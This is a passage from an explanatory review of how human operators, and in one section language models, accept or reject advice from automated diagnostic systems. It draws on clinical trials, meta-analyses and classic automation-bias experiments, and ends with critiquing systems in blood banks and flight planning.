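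The system's accuracy matters just as much. Suppose the technician recovers none of the cases and keeps the same two rejection rates. If the system were right 99 per cent of the time, he would correct 6 and spoil 99 of every 1,000 suggestions. His overrides improve the results only if the system is right less than about 86 per cent of the time. Overrides that used to improve a plant's results may therefore worsen them once it installs a more accurate system.

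The operator can respond by changing his criterion, or how readily he rejects suggestions. The next table varies this criterion and keeps his sensitivity the same, again on the assumption that he recovers no wrongly rejected case.

| How readily he rejects | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 10) | Right suggestions rejected (of 90) | Correct results out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very readily | 9 | 36 | 63 |
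| As in the example | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| At the best criterion for accuracy | 2.5 | 1.3 | 91 |

At the best criterion, the operator still accepts about three-quarters of the wrong suggestions and gets only about one more case in a hundred right than the system does alone. To do much better, he would need greater sensitivity, perhaps from a better instrument, or time to recover the correct suggestions he rejects.

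These totals count every error equally. If acting on a wrong suggestion wrecks a motor and rejecting a right one causes an hour's delay, it makes sense to reject suggestions more readily. The technician's actual criterion would be the best one if accepting a wrong suggestion were about four times as bad as rejecting a right one. An auditor who sees only that his overrides reduced accuracy might tell him to stop, even though he is weighing the harms sensibly.

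Designers usually set the machine's threshold to give the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the machine and the person together, because their combined performance depends on how the person monitors and how much other work the person has.

For example, suppose that 20 faults occur in a month and an operator has time to investigate 50 alerts. A sensitive alarm catches 19 of the faults but also raises 200 false alarms. He can investigate fewer than a quarter of these 219 alerts, so if he picks them at random he will find about four faults. A less sensitive alarm catches only 15 faults but raises 30 false alarms. He can investigate all 45 alerts and find all 15 faults.

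Sorkin and Woods modelled the operator and the machine as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. Their errors can be correlated, for example, when the operator checks an alert against the same faulty sensor that triggered it. The operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, therefore depends on the available evidence as well as on skill.

### Two rates based on the operator's first judgment

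A technician may accept a right suggestion only because he had already reached the same diagnosis. Sensitivity calculated over all suggestions gives him credit for this, although the suggestion didn't influence him. To find out how advice changes decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They defined two rates:

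relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments changed to follow correct advice ÷ all wrong first judgments that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first judgments kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgments that met wrong advice

Suppose the technician first blames the relay in 10 cases where the system correctly names the impeller. If he switches to the system's diagnosis in 4 of them, his relative AI reliance is 40 per cent. Suppose that in another 5 cases he is right at first and the system is wrong. If he keeps his diagnosis in 4 of those, his relative self-reliance is 80 per cent.

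Neither rate means much alone, because an operator can score 100 per cent on self-reliance by always keeping his own answer, or 100 per cent on AI reliance by always accepting the system's. Adding the two rates gives a quick check. The total is 100 per cent for an operator who follows opposing advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, so only a higher total shows that he can tell good advice from bad.

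Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, choosing reviews on which the advice was wrong half the time. The 100 participants who saw advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72 per cent and a relative AI reliance of 30 per cent. They therefore kept their first answer about as often when the advice was wrong (72 per cent) as when it was right (70 per cent), which suggests that they were mostly reluctant to change it. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72 per cent as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Fake reviews are hard to spot, and these participants had got only 55.5 per cent right on their own.

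Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found somewhat better discrimination in ten datasets on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy and false news. When advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it 34 per cent of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was incorrect. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4, which isn't comparable with the technician's 1.5 because his figure includes the easy cases where he and the system agreed from the start. Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, so a positive criterion in their paper means reluctance to accept advice.

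Low sensitivity and a poor criterion need different remedies. In one of the ten sets, people judged hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy and the AI with 87 per cent. Berger and colleagues calculated that these people would have done much better just by accepting more advice. In another set, people classified book reviews with 88 per cent accuracy and the AI with 84 per cent. These people's criterion was already close to neutral, so they could have improved substantially only by getting better at recognising which advice was right.

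The two rates also show when a person and the system together are more accurate than the system alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, this happens if the person keeps a correct judgment against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong judgment against correct advice, provided nothing changes in the cases where they agreed. In the data of Berger and colleagues, only the AI was right in about 21 of every 100 cases, and only the person was right in about 13. At the average rates, people kept their correct judgment in about 10 of those 13 cases and their wrong judgment in about 14 of the 21. They were more accurate than they would have been without advice, but on average less accurate than the AI alone.

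### What the reliance rates leave out

To calculate either rate, researchers must know the correct answer and record the operator's judgment before showing the suggestion. Recording that first judgment changes the task. An operator who has already studied the case may be better prepared to reject bad advice, but may also cling to the first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspected that clinging to first answers contributed to the low rate of following correct advice in their experiment. The rates may therefore be inaccurate for operators who normally see the suggestion straight away.

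The rates also exclude every case where the first judgment and the advice agree. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the advice or on their own view. Some of these cases matter a great deal for safety. If the technician and the system both blame the winding because both used the same bad current reading, the error affects neither rate. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts this error as over-reliance, but it can't show that the technician would have made the same mistake alone.

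Comparing two operators is difficult because their rates come from different sets of cases. An expert makes few wrong first judgments, and those are probably in the hardest cases, where correct advice may be difficult to recognise. An expert who accepts a smaller share of corrections than a beginner therefore isn't necessarily worse at telling good advice from bad. Researchers have little data on how experts and beginners compare, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants.

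### A language model in the operator's place

The same rates can describe how a language model accepts or rejects another program's output. Kim tested seven models on 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant. No human operators took part. Each model first diagnosed each run from a numerical summary of the process, then diagnosed it again with the output of a specialist program trained to recognise the faults.

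The models alone were right 64.7 per cent of the time on average. Their accuracy rose to 77.4 per cent when they were given the specialist's diagnosis, but the specialist alone was right 83.3 per cent of the time. Comparing the models only with their own earlier scores would show a large improvement, but would not show that adding a language model had made the specialist's diagnoses less accurate.

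Across the seven models, the specialist was right and the model's first diagnosis was wrong in 295 cases. The models missed 140 of these corrections (47 per cent). In another 99 cases the model was right and the specialist was wrong, and the models lost 15 of those correct judgments (15 per cent). In this test, failing to accept good advice caused far more errors than accepting bad advice.

| Model | Corrections accepted | Correct judgments kept |
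|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 kept its own diagnosis whenever it disagreed with the specialist and one of them was right. Because it was already as accurate as the specialist, this didn't lower its accuracy, but it missed all 15 available corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always copied the specialist, yet it is the only model whose kept judgments outnumber its missed corrections, by 3 to 2. A model can therefore pass this test while doing very little filtering of its own.

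Someone who always knew which source to believe would have been right 92.8 per cent of the time. This is an upper limit, since a real operator doesn't have the answers, but it shows how much the two sources could have added to each other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly proposes comparing people's actual results with the best results possible from the information in their own predictions and the AI's.

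Kim also had each model diagnose again without any advice. A model may change its answer between attempts, and Kim could otherwise have mistaken such a change for the effect of the specialist's advice. When a model was right and the specialist wrong, the repeat never produced the specialist's wrong answer, so the advice was very probably responsible when a model adopted that answer. Studies of people could use the same control, because a person may also change their answer on a second look.

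The prompt stated that the specialist's diagnosis was not itself physical evidence, which may have contributed to the missed corrections. Kim added an instruction to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better, without automatically deferring to either source. The models then gave up only 6 correct judgments but missed 161 corrections. When the prompt also reminded each model of its first diagnosis, their accuracy fell to 72.2 per cent. They missed 215 corrections but gave up no correct judgments, so they would have scored perfectly on a measure that counted only how often they accepted wrong advice.

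## How often experts accept wrong suggestions, and under what conditions

In Kim's chemical plant study, the language models erred mostly by rejecting good advice. Trained people do this too, but they also often follow wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when a decision-support system suggested the right diagnosis, and 40 per cent when it suggested a wrong one.

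Some experts have resisted wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21 per cent. How often experts accept wrong suggestions depends on the task and the conditions, so a rate found in one study can't be assumed to apply in another hospital or plant.

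### A trial with deliberately wrong chatbot advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led a randomized trial on this question between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

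Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference works and, if they wished, read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

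Participants named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed the next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. The total score depended mainly on the final diagnosis, which earned 18 points if it was the most accurate and 9 if it was a reasonable alternative. Every other item earned a point or less.

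Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, Qazi and colleagues estimated the gap at 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each case with an error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The advice can't have misled those who never looked at it, so the loss would be about 40 points among those who did.

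Both estimates are rough, because one case may have affected the next. A physician who spotted an error in the second case might have ignored good advice in the third, and lost points there too. Part of the 14-point gap could then be due to under-reliance.

The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every physician in it had taken the training. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning signal helped 72 physicians who had AI training.

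### Whether wrong advice from a colleague would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, replying to the trial, objected that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. For example, a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a physician, but that would not be called automation bias.

I think the objection is right about what this design can show. Showing automation bias requires some evidence that the advice had more influence because it came from a system. Both groups in this trial had advice from ChatGPT, and the only difference was whether it contained errors. The result shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they gave the advice extra weight because a machine produced it.

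Adding a third group of physicians who see the same recommendations, with the same three errors, presented as a senior colleague's opinion would settle this. If this group lost as many points, the problem would be misleading advice in general, whereas a smaller loss would mean the difference was due to the machine's authority.

A fourth group, given no advice, would be needed to show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. If they would have scored 78 per cent on their own, error-free advice would have raised their scores by about 7 points and partly wrong advice would have lowered them by about 5. If they would have scored 70 per cent, even the partly wrong advice helped overall.

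*Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that made something close to the first comparison. Physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although short written advice on an X-ray differs from a chatbot's long, fluent answer.

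Wrong advice may also be worse than none. In the life-support simulation of Manzey and colleagues, many students accepted the program's wrong diagnosis of a fault that nearly all the students working without the program diagnosed correctly. These were engineering students, so the result may not hold for physicians.

A hospital that relies on physicians to catch a model's errors has a problem whether physicians are especially prone to accept wrong answers from models or accept them from any source. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians accept wrong answers from any source, teaching them to test a diagnosis may do more good than teaching them about language models. A model's error can also reach more people than a colleague's, because the model can give the same wrong advice in thousands of hospitals.

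### Experts who reject correct advice

Experts can also gain little from advice that is better than their own judgment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

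The trial shows that a good model didn't improve physicians' diagnoses much, but it doesn't show where the benefit was lost. Some physicians may have seen correct diagnoses and rejected them. Others may have used the chatbot only to look up a fact and never seen its diagnosis. The researchers may also have given the model fuller information than the physicians did.

A second trial compared the same physicians' answers before and after advice from GPT-4. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians saw a heart trace and a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, then recovered, and didn't think it was serious. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, received help from GPT-4 and could then change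 their answers. For the first two questions they read a prepared GPT-4 response, and for the other two they could ask the model whatever they wanted.

On the first question, only 12 per cent of the physicians chose the best answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62 per cent would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26 per cent would have seen the patient again in a week. The video showed half of the physicians a white man and the other half a Black woman. After the advice, many physicians changed their minds, and overall accuracy rose by about 18 points in both groups, from 47 to 65 per cent in the first and from 63 to 80 per cent in the second.

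These physicians were willing to change their minds but kept most of their mistakes. In the first group, the average number of wrong answers out of four fell from about 2.1 to 1.4. In the second, it fell from 1.5 to 0.8. The trial had no group that reviewed the questions again without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. A researcher was also watching over a video link, which may have made the physicians more willing to reconsider.

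It is hard to tell whether the physicians were judging the advice or just following it, because the advice in the trial was nearly always right. A physician who changed every answer to match the model would have improved, and would have looked the same as one who weighed the advice carefully. When Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department, so a physician who copied every answer might have got worse with that version.

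In the chat logs, some physicians appeared to use the model to test their own ideas. One wrote that they believed a certain heart drug was unsuitable and asked whether this was correct. Others pasted in the whole case and asked for the answer. Asking for the answer gives the model more chance to correct a mistake the physician hasn't noticed, but also to introduce a new one.

In another randomized trial, 92 physicians worked through five complex cases about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources, according to NEJM Clinician. But Goh and colleagues point out that the physicians with GPT-4 didn't do better than the model alone.

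Specialists may be especially reluctant to take advice. The nurse pilot study contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, who in 2025 tested 223 dermatologists on pictures of skin. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they mostly kept to their own judgment and made little use of the AI.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

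Individual trials differ so much that it helps to combine them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

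The experiments used different scales, so the analysis converted each result into a standardized difference called Hedges' g:

g = (score of the pair − score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The statistic g includes a small correction for sample size. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the comparison.

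| Which experiments | Pair compared with | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| All | the person alone | +0.64 |
| All | the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | the better of the two | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | the better of the two | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI alone | the better of the two | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | the better of the two | −0.54 |

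AI usually helped people, but a person working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Diagnosis most resembles the experiments with fixed options, where the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. In creative work the combination did better on average, and although that gain was not clearly different from zero, the results for the two kinds of task clearly differed.

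Which of the two was better alone made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. In two of the tasks:

- People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent. Together they reached 90 per cent.
- People recognised fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent.

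The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI's answer. This seems plausible, but the same pattern could also arise without any change in judgment. If the pump technician keeps the same rejection rates while the system gets better, his overrides do more harm.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, an updated analysis from September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues questioned how far these results apply to people who have worked with a system for some time. They coded whether participants in the same 74 papers had a chance to learn. Participants usually did not, since a typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

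The average g against the better of the two was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, but the evidence is tentative because the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers. The average in those experiments was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without, though only 24 effect sizes came from experiments with both feedback and explanations.

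None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. According to the reanalysis, feedback also teaches people little if it is late or unreliable, which is common at work. A physician who sends a patient home may never hear what happened, whereas a technician who wrongly replaces a relay may find out the same afternoon.

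Clinical reviews are consistent with the original finding. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an abstract reposted by the health information forum HIFA, covers 52 clinical studies. It reports that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone, though they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

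### Workload

Operators doing several jobs at once have less time to notice a system's mistakes. The classic demonstration is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected any faults. Sometimes the routine failed to respond to a fault, and the volunteer had to notice and correct it.

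Many volunteers missed most of these failures when all three tasks were running. In a second experiment, they only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the failures very efficiently. They evidently could see the faults, but were mostly looking elsewhere in the first experiment.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. The students made more errors with incorrect alerts than with none. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases increased this effect. An incorrect alert led students to change a correct prescription in roughly two-thirds of the simple scenarios and half of the complex ones.

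These results may differ because only some of the extra work had to be done at the same moment as the main task. The volunteer had to attend to the joystick and the gauges at once, while an interrupted student could come back to the prescription and find everything still on the screen. A nurse who has to watch six monitors is more like the volunteer, and a physician reading test results between phone calls is more like the student.

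People defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Similarly, students in the earlier process-control experiments were most likely to skip the checks that took the most effort. Putting the decisive reading next to the suggestion may therefore help an operator more than an extra ten minutes would.

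The registration of Qazi's trial lists time pressure and fatigue among the factors that may worsen automation bias, but the trial didn't vary either. Its participants had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and no other patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies in this field have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. How often experts accept wrong suggestions when other patients are waiting is still mostly unknown.

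### The system's past reliability

The 1993 experiments also first showed that people become less watchful when automation performs steadily. The automatic routine handled a constant share of faults for some volunteers, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant routine detected about 33 per cent of its failures, while those with the changing routine detected about 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

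It would be a mistake to conclude that unreliable systems are safer. The number of errors that get through depends on both the system and the operator:

errors that get through = errors the system makes × share that the operator misses

If an improved system lowered an operator's detection rate from 82 to 33 per cent, the share of errors the operator missed would rise from 18 to 67 per cent. The system would then have to make about 73 per cent fewer errors to keep the number of missed errors the same. The plant would be worse off if the system's errors fell by half and better off if they fell by nine-tenths, although the operator would then contribute very little.

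Experiments that test whether people accept wrong diagnoses from a program often start with a run of correct ones. This builds trust but makes it difficult to measure how much the run itself matters. Reichenbach and colleagues varied whether the program failed early, and found that students who had seen it fail were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. But *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which the order of right and wrong suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted the next one.

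Seeing a failure may also discourage people from using a good system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. The students in the process-control simulation could verify each later diagnosis within seconds and so learn that the program was usually right, but clinicians who stop using a system after its first mistake have no later suggestions to check.

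### The operator's experience

Some of the clearest figures on the effect of experience come from radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

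| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Minimum sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column applies the earlier sensitivity formula to these results. A radiologist who gives an incorrect rating after a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion, so the inexperienced group rejected 20.3 per cent of the correct suggestions. After a wrong suggestion, the group rated only 19.8 per cent of the images correctly. The sensitivity is a minimum, because a radiologist may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating.

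On these figures, inexperienced radiologists may have been unable to distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists did much better. A general tendency to reject suggestions doesn't explain the difference, since they rejected slightly fewer correct suggestions than inexperienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, however, they still gave an incorrect rating more than half the time.

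The experiment probably doesn't show how often radiologists would accept wrong suggestions in a clinic. Three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, and a clinic would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong that often. Radiologists also disagree about BI-RADS ratings without AI, and comparing right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how they would have rated the same images alone.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern among primary care physicians and medical students diagnosing ear infections. At least in this study, the most experienced physicians were harder to mislead and easier to correct than the students. One ratio, in which values above 1 mean that the AI was misleading people towards wrong diagnoses, was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for physicians with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten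 years and 0.9 for those with more. A second ratio, which measured how far people held on to their own wrong decisions when the AI was right, fell from 1.1 for students to 0.68 for the most experienced physicians.

The analysis of 52 clinical studies nevertheless found that junior clinicians benefited more from AI than senior ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, points out that the group that gains most from right suggestions is therefore also most at risk from wrong ones. However, specialists can also be inexperienced at the particular task the system does well. In the same study, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

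Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type across their experiments. Experience may still protect people from wrong advice. If it also leaves them less to gain from right advice, the two effects can cancel out in an average score.

### Loss of practice

Experience protects operators only while they keep practicing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice on which an operator's skill depends. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. But people lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has mostly monitored for several years may no longer have the skill to take over.

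Bainbridge applied this to thinking as well as to manual control. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop good ways of solving problems by trying them and seeing the results. Operators also take over in unusual conditions, when the task needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of that time relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that background. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

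In the meta-analysis, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two only when the people were better than the AI to begin with. If an operator's own diagnoses get worse from lack of practice while the system improves, the combination can go from outperforming either alone to doing worse than the better one.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction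 with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to expect the AI to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off.

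However, the study can't establish that the AI caused the drop, because it was observational and had no group of doctors who kept working without AI over the same months. Patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, about 74 per cent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Randomized trials have generally found that this kind of AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet these doctors found fewer with it than they had before without it. Either they had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to change a habit of attention.

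Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the AI for a year and then having all of them examine patients without it. Measuring where the doctors look and how long they take would help show whether they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like or had stopped searching for one. Practice without the AI might restore their ability to recognize adenomas, but if they had only stopped searching, changing how they use the AI might be enough.

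## Asking for the operator's own diagnosis first

To keep operators in practice, a designer can reverse the usual order with a critiquing system, which comments on the operator's own diagnosis or plan instead of proposing one first. The operator has then also thought about the case before seeing the system's assessment.

### One blood sample, two kinds of system

Much of the early research on critiquing took place in blood banks. People who have been pregnant or had a transfusion can carry antibodies against other people's red blood cells, and a medical technologist has to identify these antibodies before the next transfusion. She mixes the patient's plasma with test cells whose antigens (the surface molecules that antibodies attack) are known. If a cell doesn't react, she can usually rule out its antigens as targets. The remaining antigens have to account for the cells that did react.

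Suppose only two antigens, called E and Jka, are still on the list:

| Test cell | E | Jka | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Double dose | Yes |
| 2 | Absent | Single dose | No |
| 3 | Present | Absent | Yes |
| 4 | Absent | Absent | No |

An antibody against E would explain the whole pattern. The technologist crosses off Jka because cell 2 carries it and didn't react. This is a mistake, because the donor of cell 2 inherited Jka from only one parent, and a weak antibody may react only with cells that have a double dose of Jka. If the patient has such an antibody, transfusing blood with Jka could be dangerous.

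A critiquing system records that the technologist has crossed off Jka because of cell 2. It checks this step against its rules, one of which requires a double-dose cell, and displays a comment that cell 2 has only a single dose. The technologist then decides whether to put Jka back on the list and test another cell with a double dose of Jka and no E. If she had left Jka on the list, no comment would have appeared.

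A system that proposes first would fill in the list itself, showing E as identified and Jka as still possible, and recommend the extra test. If its rules are complete, both systems lead to the same test, and the one that proposes first probably gets there sooner.

Suppose the designers forgot the rule about doses. The system that proposes first crosses off Jka and shows a finished list that fits every reaction. A technologist who knows about doses could still catch the error, but nothing on the screen draws her attention to cell 2. With the critiquing system, the same technologist routinely leaves Jka on the list. The system then warns that cell 2 rules it out, and she can see at once that the warning ignores the dose.

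A technologist who doesn't know about doses gets no help from either system. When she crosses off Jka, the critiquing system has no rule against it, so no comment appears, and she may take this silence as approval.

Bayes' rule shows how much the system's silence should raise the operator's confidence in her diagnosis. Suppose her diagnoses are right 80 per cent of the time, and the system comments on 90 per cent of her wrong diagnoses and 5 per cent of her right ones. Silence is then 9.5 times as likely after a right diagnosis as after a wrong one, and it raises the probability that she is right from 80 to 97 per cent. If the system's rules don't cover the case, which she can't tell from a blank screen, silence may be just as likely after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one, in which case the probability stays at 80 per cent.

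### Experiments in blood banks

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared medical technologists who used AIDA, a critiquing system, with others who had no decision support. Both groups worked on four antibody cases, and the technologists with AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer across all four (p < 0.000005).

One of the four cases lay beyond the system's competence. The technologists with AIDA also tended to do better on that case, but Guerlain and colleagues called this only a trend. The lack of obvious harm is encouraging, because people often do worse with incorrect advice than with none. But a single case can't establish that critiquing is safe whenever a case exceeds a system's knowledge. The result could be quite different if the system's gaps lie where technologists are also weak.

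They attribute the benefit to people having a basis for judging what the computer tells them when they do the task themselves. The comparison with unaided technologists can't test this explanation, because a system that proposed the answers might have reduced misdiagnoses just as much. Testing it requires an experiment in which both groups have a computer and only the computer's role differs.

The same research group ran a pilot study of this kind with 32 certified technologists, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (published online in 2020, though the work dates from the 1990s). In one version, the computer completed parts of the analysis at the technologist's request. In the other, it monitored the technologists as they did the analysis and critiqued their work along the way. Technologists who could hand over parts of the work made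 29 per cent more errors than those whose work was critiqued.

That figure is relative, so there were 129 errors with the other version for every 100 with the critiquing version. The technologists in the first version also chose when to hand work over, so this help was milder than a suggestion that appears unasked. The result supports critiquing more directly than the comparison with unaided technologists does, but the pilot study had only 32 people, so its estimate of the difference is rough.

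### Pilots who received a route and pilots who drew one

An early suggestion can also affect which alternatives an operator considers. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to reroute four flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning program. Ten pilots used each version:

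- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- With the automatic version, the pilot had both of these tools, but a route from the computer was already on the screen when the case began.

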